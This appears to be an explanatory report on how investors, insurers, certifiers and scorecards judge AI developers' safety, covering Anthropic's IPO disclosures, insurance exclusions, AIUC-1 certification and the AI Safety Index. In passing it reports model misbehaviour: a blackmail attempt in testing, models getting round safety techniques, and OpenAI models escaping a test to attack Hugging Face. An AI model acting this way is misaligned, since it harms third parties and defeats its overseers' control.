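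Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because the filing is extreme for a prospectus but more restrained than Anthropic usually is. An investor comparing Anthropic with SpaceX would learn more from how each company describes a particular control, such as who can stop a release, than from the number of pages.

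### "Could happen" and "has happened"

Companies usually describe risk factors as events that could happen and might hurt the business. American courts have considered whether this wording is misleading when the event has already happened.

In March 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts on Google+, its social network. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the main claims in an investor lawsuit go ahead. It held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

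Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that third parties could misuse its users' data. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and Facebook knew. In 2023 the same court let investors' suit over this warning proceed as well, even though the misuse had not yet damaged Facebook's business when the report was published. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Courts elsewhere have sometimes been more lenient because they read risk factors as statements about the future, not the past. The two rulings that let suits proceed found only that investors had a case to argue, not that either company had deceived anyone. Both suits also concerned periodic reports, where investors have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They don't have to show this when they sue a company over its registration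 statement.

An investor can go through the risk factors, separate events that have happened from those that might happen, and ask a different question about each group.

| What Anthropic discloses | Type of statement | What an investor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group used Claude Code in an attempt to break into about 30 targets | Event | How long did detection take, and which control changed afterwards? |
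| Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques | Present fact | Which techniques, and does the company still rely on them? |
| Models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | Possibility | Has this happened in tests, and has it happened outside them? |
| Someone could disable a safeguard inadvertently | Possibility | When did this last happen, and who noticed? |
| Dangerous capabilities may surface only after release | Possibility | Has the company ever restricted a released model for this reason? |

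Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* points out that several of the risks worded as possibilities are based on reported incidents, including a model's attempt at blackmail in 2025. Conditional wording is therefore poor evidence that nothing has happened yet. The blackmail attempt does not make the wording unlawful, because it took place in a test and Anthropic published it at the time, so informed investors already knew.

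The law also lets a company withhold much of what an investor concerned about safety would most like to see. The company has to disclose only material information, and a test that staff waived without consequences will rarely be material. An investor can learn a lot about a company's safety process from such near misses, but still has to ask about them.

### Who can overrule a safety decision?

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risk of capability outpacing safety was "a governance issue". A prospectus is good evidence on governance because it must disclose who holds which votes.

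The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters regardless of how many other shares exist. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so four of them can decide for the group, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock and elects a majority of the board, while the founders' votes decide the remaining seats.

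Suppose a pension fund wants Anthropic to hold back a model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. The fund can propose a resolution, but the founders can defeat it even if every other shareholder votes in favour. Opposing the directors would be no more effective. The fund could also go to court, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over that balance if together they hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, this is only about 24,000 shares. But the directors will normally win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject, so in practice the fund's remaining option is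 to sell its shares. People whom a model harms cannot bring this kind of suit.

The arrangement works equally well against a shareholder who wants the model released sooner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. This is an advantage for safety if the founders are careful, because shareholders can lose more from a delay than from an accident that harms others. But the structure also protects careless founders from shareholder pressure.

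The Trust is supposed to guard against this. Thezvi doubts that it will, because the founders and employees together can overrule it and because it seems to him a body for good governance with no particular strength in AI safety. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. To settle the matter, an investor would need to know whether the committee sees test results before a release, and whether either body has ever changed management's mind.

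### What the share price shows

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Buyers wanted more shares than the company had first planned to sell, despite 93 pages of warnings.

Some of that demand had nothing to do with the warnings. Index funds must buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, without judging its safety. Intropic, a London analytics firm, estimated that these funds would need shares equal to about 28 percent of those on offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* predicted that much of this buying would happen in December, so the funds did not set the $83 price. But anyone buying in the offering could count on selling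 to them later. The shares were scarcer still because only about 6 percent of the company's stock was on offer.

Investors who have decided whether to invest mostly talk about money. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford told Reuters that his firm was betting on Anthropic to remain at the frontier. Joel Shulman of ERShares, who turned down the chance to invest over the summer, told Kiplinger (2026) that he was concerned about the valuation, spending commitments, competition and doubtful long-term profits, not the technology. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research is an exception. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that model misbehaviour raises the question of whether AI companies can scale.

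The contrary view is that share prices reflect known risks even if most buyers never study them. A few well-informed traders can move a price by refusing to buy a share they think is too expensive or by betting against it. Anthropic published its risks three weeks before the sale, so on this view the $83 price was already lower because of them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had raised the possibility that some investors might also value the stock less because the company is a public benefit corporation.

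The share price may well include a deduction for the risk of a ruinous accident, but nobody can work out the size of that deduction from the price alone. If buyers think a company would be worth $1.6 trillion without such an accident, and that there is a 5 percent chance of one making it worthless, they will pay $1.52 trillion. They will pay the same if they think it would be worth $1.9 trillion and the chance is 20 percent. The price also reflects only losses that fall on shareholders. It contains almost no information about the risk that AI kills everyone, because investors would have no reason to prefer one asset to another in that case. Thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would then perform identically.

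Now that Anthropic's shares trade, investors may learn more from changes in the price than from its level. If the company disclosed that a release control had failed and its shares fell while those of other AI companies held steady, traders would evidently have placed some value on the control, though they might be worried only about a delayed product.

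## What do insurers and certificates check?

An insurer has to price particular losses, whereas a share price reflects buyers' overall view of a company. The insurer can ask for evidence before agreeing to cover those losses. This may include certificates from assessors confirming that a company or product meets a published standard.

### Underwriting without a loss history

An insurance underwriter decides whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms. A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers crash, but as EconoFact points out, insurers have no reliable data of this kind on AI incidents. A few years without a serious failure would not make up for this, since even careless developers rarely have one.

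Underwriters start with a questionnaire. They might ask a developer what its models can access, who approves releases and what has gone wrong before. The answers deserve more trust than a sales brochure, because an insurer can often refuse to pay if the applicant misstated something important. But questionnaires designed for hacking and data theft can miss the main risks from AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the finding, but the general point is reasonable. For example, a second login step may keep a thief out of an account, but it won't stop a model from misusing access the company gave it.

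Underwriters also want evidence that controls work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, tests them in simulations. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that its certification put ElevenLabs' voice agents through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations before insurers offered to cover them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls such testing a de facto audit of the technology. The tests reveal more about the product than about the company, and their results are hard to turn into a price. An underwriter can prefer an agent that fails 10 of 5,000 tests to one that fails 100, but estimating claims also requires knowing how often real customers create the simulated situations and what each failure costs.

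Insurers use contract terms to limit their losses if they underestimate a risk. A policy limit caps the insurer's total payout, a sublimit caps the payout for one type of loss, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from coverage. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes insurers using exclusions, sublimits and separate pricing for AI. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of up to $50 million. A 5 percent annual chance of paying that in full costs the insurer an average of $2.5 million a year, while a 0.5 percent chance costs $250,000. An insurer that can't tell which probability is right will probably charge closer to the higher figure or decline coverage, so a high premium may reflect the insurer's uncertainty as much as the actual risk.

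### What an AI exclusion means

Many business policies neither include nor exclude AI, an arrangement insurers call "silent" cover. Hindustan Times reports that the broker Aon puts more than 90 percent of insured AI risk in this category. AIUC argues in its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have left most of their exposure to AI agents unpriced. Some people in the industry think these warnings are overblown and meant to promote new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

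Insurers have begun to exclude AI from corporate policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to directors' and professional liability policies and rules out claims about a policyholder's own AI procedures, which leaves the insurer little reason to examine them.

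Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such exclusions.

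An exclusion is almost no evidence about an individual developer, because an insurer can add the same clause to the policies of restaurants and law firms without examining any AI company. Insurers often worry most about correlated losses, where many customers lose money at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If they all rely on one model and fail together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. It might exclude that risk even if the most careful developer in the industry made the model.

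The terms an insurer offers a particular developer can be more revealing. An investor could ask for the company's insurance applications, any refusals, and the conditions of its cover. A refusal after testing, or a demand that the company fix a specific control, is much more informative than a refusal because the insurer has stopped covering AI, which reveals little about the developer.

Dedicated AI insurance exists, but the cover is small for a frontier developer. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), though one source put the figure significantly lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead, and that Anthropic was using its own resources towards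 a $1.5 billion settlement. Much of this pressure came from copyright claims, so the shortage of cover is poor evidence about either company's safety process.

The wording of a dedicated policy can narrow coverage further. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to any frontier model.

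### What the credentials certify

Three credentials appear often in AI companies' sales material. The company being assessed normally pays for each one, which gives the assessor a reason to please it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and correction of failures. An assessor reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and is good evidence that a company has reached something like the *defined* level of the software ladder. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so even a reckless developer can pass if it documents its decisions and follows its own rules.

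SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession and covers the controls of companies that provide services to others. It produces an accountant's report, not a certificate. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report judges the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. In a Type 2 test, for example, the accountant might check whether the company cut off access on time for 25 employees who left. Customers should read the exceptions, which list failed tests, because a company can receive a favourable overall opinion despite them.

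AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Its six principles are security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact, according to Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC authorised. A company seeking certification chooses which agents to submit, and Schellman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. Auditors examine the company's policies and operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests quarterly, which suits products that change often.

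AIUC runs the standard, authorises the auditors, helps applicants close gaps, tests their agents and arranges insurance. By contrast, accreditation rules forbid an ISO certification body from advising a client on the management system it will certify. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early backer of AIUC, which would matter if AIUC assessed Anthropic.

| Credential | Model training | Internal use | Catastrophic risk |
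|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the company includes it in the scope | If the company includes it in the scope | The company decides how much risk is acceptable |
| SOC 2 | Only security and related controls, and only if training systems are part of the described service | Same restriction | No |
| AIUC-1 | No | Only for an internal agent that the company submits | Some misuse of the submitted agent, but not the developer's wider decisions |

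Companies also cite the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This voluntary guidance from 2023 groups risk management tasks under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issues no certificate for it, so a claim to be "aligned with NIST" is the company's own judgement unless someone else has checked. The framework is still a useful source of questions, and AIUC-1 draws on it.

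### Valid certificates, uncovered risk

Hexham AI, the hypothetical developer from the due diligence example, wants to sell a customer-support agent to a bank. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Real companies also hold all three, including Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors. The bank's risk officer has read about the OpenAI models that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and wants to know whether Hexham could cause a similar incident.

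She reads the scope of each document. The ISO certificate covers the design and operation of AI products for customers, the SOC 2 report covers the servers that run those products and hold customer data, and the AIUC-1 certificate covers the support agent. Meanwhile, Hexham's researchers are testing an unreleased model's hacking ability on separate machines, and a misconfigured setting lets the model reach the internet.

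All three assessors did their jobs properly, but none of them looked at those machines. If the model breaks into another company's server, Hexham can keep displaying its certificates, and a policy that covers only the support agent will not pay out.

The certificates help the bank judge whether Hexham protects customer data and whether the support agent resists known attacks. To judge the research machines, the risk officer needs their network settings, the record of who approved the test, and evidence that an alarm would reach someone able to stop the test. Hexham could extend its ISO certificate to cover research. It would then have to assess and document these risks, but it would still set the criteria itself.

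### Would insurers make good inspectors?

The argument for relying on insurers is that they lose money when they misjudge a risk. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) sets out the theory that insurers will charge less to cover safer systems, which rewards developers for improving them. Insurers could also require independent audits before covering leading developers, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). American insurers set a precedent when they began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century, but boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn what made them fail.

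A certifier's incentive to test strictly also depends on who pays the claims. AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs policy. A certifier that earns fees while other companies pay the claims has less to lose from a lenient test, although those companies might stop working with it.

Some insurance conditions could make safety processes worse. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internally reported safety issue to deny cover to executives, according to Hindustan Times. That risk might lead executives to act on warnings, or to discourage staff from writing them down.

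Rare, very large losses are a bigger problem, because an insurer has a financial stake only in losses up to the policy limit. Suppose two developers each have a $50 million policy. Each year, Developer A has a 10 percent chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Developer B is better at preventing ordinary accidents, so its chance of the $50 million accident is only 2 percent, but its chance of the catastrophe is 1 percent.

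| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $15 million | $1,001 million |
| Insurer's average cost, $50 million limit | About $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Insurer's average cost, $5 billion limit | $5.5 million | $51 million |

With the smaller limit, the insurer should charge Developer B less than a third as much, even though B is expected to do nearly 67 times as much harm. With the larger limit, it should charge B more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits could reach the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that cover on that scale doesn't exist today.

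The developer has to pay for losses above the policy limit, if it can. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses, PYMNTS reports. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash and short-term investments exceeds the estimated direct damage, but the company needs that money for its computing commitments, and most developers have far less. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

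Even a $5 billion coverage limit would help only if the insurer could tell a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 0.01 percent chance. The insurer could not do that from claims records, so it would have to examine how the developer trains and tests its models before release.

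## What do public safety scorecards measure?

Outsiders who cannot examine a developer's training and testing can consult public scorecards, which are free to read and grade several developers on one scale. Scorecard compilers decide what to count, how much weight to give each item and what evidence to accept. These decisions determine how far a grade reflects the maturity of a developer's safety process.

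### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff chose the companies mainly from a leaderboard of model performance and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

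The staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters developers seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did not.

The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade, July 2026 |
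|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, evaluates, treats and governs risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable systems, safety research | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
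| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, stance on regulation | B+ |

Seven experts in AI research and governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains closest to their own fields. They graded against an absolute standard, so in principle all the companies could pass or all could fail. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

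Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

Many of the indicators have little to do with safety process. They include benchmark results, which describe a model, and positions on bills, which describe a company's politics. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly says that military contracts, which the reviewers treated as a developing risk, do not by themselves make a model unsafe. An investor interested in process will learn more from the grades for risk assessment, frameworks and governance than from the overall grade.

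### From domain grades to a final grade

The institute converts each reviewer's letter grade into a number and averages them within each domain. A C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. If five reviewers give a company two Cs, two C+s and a B- in one domain, its score there is 2.26. The final score is the average of the six domain scores, so the four existential safety indicators count as much as the ten for information sharing.

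Averaging the published letter grades does not exactly reproduce the final score. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its final score is 2.66, apparently because the institute rounds each domain score down to the nearest letter but averages the unrounded scores. Rounding also turned a small drop in OpenAI's score into a lower letter grade. Its score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28 in the 2026 edition, crossing the 2.3 boundary between C+ and C. A few reviewers each lowering one grade by one step could have caused that drop. The 2026 table lists the new grade as a C, but the text still gives OpenAI a C+.

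xAI's fall was much larger. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave it 1.17 in December.

| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |
| **Final score** | **1.17** | **0.65** |

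Most of xAI's drop came from governance and information sharing. xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and replying is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, as does nearly half the survey. Meta skipped the survey in 2025, answered it in 2026, and rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Part of each company's change in score may therefore reflect a change in its willingness to answer questions rather than in its safety work.

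The reviewers also had more substantial complaints about xAI. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a crossed capability threshold to a release decision. The reviewers may also have become stricter. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and Z.ai fell from 1.12 to 0.88 although it answered both surveys. Two reviewers had left the panel since December and one had joined. The total score doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed, so an investor should check the domain grades and the evidence behind them before concluding from a changed score that a company's process has changed.

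### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. They left out system cards and research papers, partly because large developers publish more of them. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

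For each criterion, a scorer finds the relevant passages in the framework and chooses one of seven marks between 0 and 100 percent. A framework that barely mentions the subject gets 10 percent, and one that describes a structured approach with important gaps gets 50 percent. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. Two other researchers checked all the scores for consistency.

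One criterion is whether the company states, at least in qualitative terms, how much risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. Its framework uses the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and sets no acceptable level of risk from misaligned models.

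This criterion carries about 2.3 percent of the total weight, so Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on it is worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished with 21 percent and Google DeepMind with 20, so Google DeepMind would have finished ahead if the scorers had given both companies the same mark on this criterion.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates, at 24. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42's third place therefore warrants caution, since a company advised by the scorer is likely to know what the scorer wants to see.

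The researchers estimated how much better a framework could be today by combining the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion, using the same weights. The result was 54 percent, three times the median. A company could, for example, make an executive responsible for its framework, as Anthropic has, set up a board committee on safety, as OpenAI has, and commit to internal audit, as Microsoft has.

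The gap is widest in risk governance, where a company that combined the best practices would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. In risk analysis and evaluation, the scores are 39 and 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but that good ways to analyse frontier AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a poor score for governance counts more heavily against a developer than a poor score for risk analysis, because the developer could improve its governance without waiting for a scientific advance.

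The 54 percent reflects what companies have been willing to write, and nobody has tried to use all these practices together. Sixteen of the 65 highest marks went to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it is less likely to have to keep them soon.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

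The two scorecards have five companies in common.

| Company | AI Safety Index, final score | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two rankings are almost the same, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the raters could easily share mistakes. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of the evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own reviewers gave the grades.

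Some companies appear on only one list because the scorecards use different criteria for inclusion. SaferAI covered companies that had published a framework after promising one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Mistral made the same promise but did not publish, so it came last in the AI Safety Index and got no SaferAI score. A reader who saw only SaferAI's ranking might think Cohere was the worst of the group, although several companies had published nothing to score.

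The weights have a limited effect on how companies rank, though they can decide a near tie. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's, so changing the weights would hardly ever reorder the top four. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind leads Meta in the risk treatment group but trails in the other three, so it would move ahead overall if risk treatment counted for 40 percent of the total and the others for 20 percent each.

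The evidence also comes from different dates. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent for the May 2025 version of its framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the score does not apply to the current version. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index could read the replacement, and they criticised Anthropic and three other developers for weakening their pledges to pause.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reaches different results because it measures only how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, though changes in the questions and in the companies covered may explain some of the fall. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports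 and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how hard each company tried to do well.

An investor could read that Meta is far behind Anthropic on safety and level with it on transparency, and both statements could be true.

### What ESG ratings show about disagreement

Investors have faced a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same attribute, 38 percent to differences in which attributes they included, and 6 percent to differences in how they weighted the attributes.

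Suppose two agencies publish workplace safety scores, one based on injury counts and the other on the company's written safety policy. A mine with frequent accidents and an excellent policy will score badly with the first agency and well with the second. The scores differ because the agencies measure different things, even though both calculated correctly, and changing the weights in their overall ratings would not make them agree. An investor who averages the two scores will conclude that the mine is fairly safe, which neither set of evidence supports.

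AI scorecards show some of the same disagreement over measurement. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, using the same four headings, put Meta slightly ahead. They say their scores differ from other raters' because they focus on explicit commitments, while others also consider research and system cards. That is a good explanation for differences in final scores, but less so here, where both groups were supposed to be judging frameworks. SaferAI's scorers followed fixed rules and marked down Google DeepMind's discretionary wording, whereas the institute's reviewers used their own judgement and weights. An investor who cares most about firm promises has reason to prefer SaferAI's result, while one who thinks rigid promises are unwise might prefer the institute's.

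Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the marks it gives in particular categories. The AI Safety Index may have a similar problem, since a reviewer who admires a developer's research might grade its governance generously. The companies finish in much the same order in every domain, which could be a sign of this effect, but a careful company would probably do well in every domain anyway. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

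Berg (2025), summarizing the research, points out that credit ratings can be tested against defaults, but no single outcome can show which ESG rater is right, so their disagreements are likely to persist. Raters of AI safety lack such a test too. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making all ESG raters use the same method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate. They still find some useful information in the noisy ratings. For AI developers, the useful information is more likely to be in the scores for particular practices than in the total scores.

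### Objections to scorecards

Scorecards may reward documentation more than actual practice. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their method can overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Their method also checks whether a process exists without judging its quality. The hypothetical Hexham AI could earn credit for its written approval rule, even though the rule failed when a rival launched.

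Scoring companies' documents is useful because written commitments give outsiders something to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. Reviewers can also consider what companies do in practice. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Even so, a high score shows only that a company has made commitments worth checking.

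Relying on public material also limits what scorecards can measure. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Missing information is also hard to grade. Some reviewers thought there was too little evidence to evaluate governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Chinese developers may publish fewer voluntary policies partly because they answer to regulators instead, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law.

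Still, a scorecard can make new facts public. OpenAI disclosed in its survey reply that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use. An investor could ask how long that period was, what the model could access, and who approved the arrangement. The investor would learn far more about OpenAI's process from the answers than from its C+ for risk assessment.

Some readers will distrust the raters because the raters hold strong views on AI risk. On the Future of Life Institute's website, the reviewer David Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell, another reviewer, says companies are planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can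 be done safely. A company with an excellent safety process could still oppose such a ban.

A reader who considers existential risk far-fetched could roughly test its effect on the grades by dropping that domain and averaging the other five. Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, or a B-, and the order of the top four would stay the same. The reviewers' views on existential risk therefore affect the headline finding that no company did better than a C+ much more than they affect which company came first. Leaving the domain out would also be a judgement about how much existential risk matters, and the reviewers' views could have influenced their grades in the other five domains, which this calculation cannot detect.

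Young companies may also score poorly because SaferAI compares them with industries that have had decades to learn. Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural at this stage and describe their benchmark as aspirational. They defend it by arguing that aviation and nuclear power learned partly from accidents, and that some AI accidents could be too large or irreversible to learn from in the same way. This is a reason to want high standards early, but companies may not be able to meet all of them yet. For example, all twelve companies scored zero for expressing their risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and the estimates needed to do that well may not exist.

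Comparing a company with its peers avoids most of this difficulty. OpenAI scored zero for having an executive risk officer and 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Anthropic scored 75 percent and 25 percent on the same two items. An investor could reasonably ask each company why it has not documented an arrangement that its closest rival has, and whether it already has that arrangement in practice.

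## What can reviewers with inside access establish?

A scorecard can show that a developer has promised something, but to find out whether staff keep the promise, someone has to read the company's records, test its systems and talk to the people who run them. A few developers now let outsiders do some of this. In an external review, an outside body sees some non-public information and gives a written judgement of the developer's own safety argument. An audit is more demanding, because the auditor independently verifies the company's claims and practices against a standard. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at frontier developers.

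### Four levels of assurance

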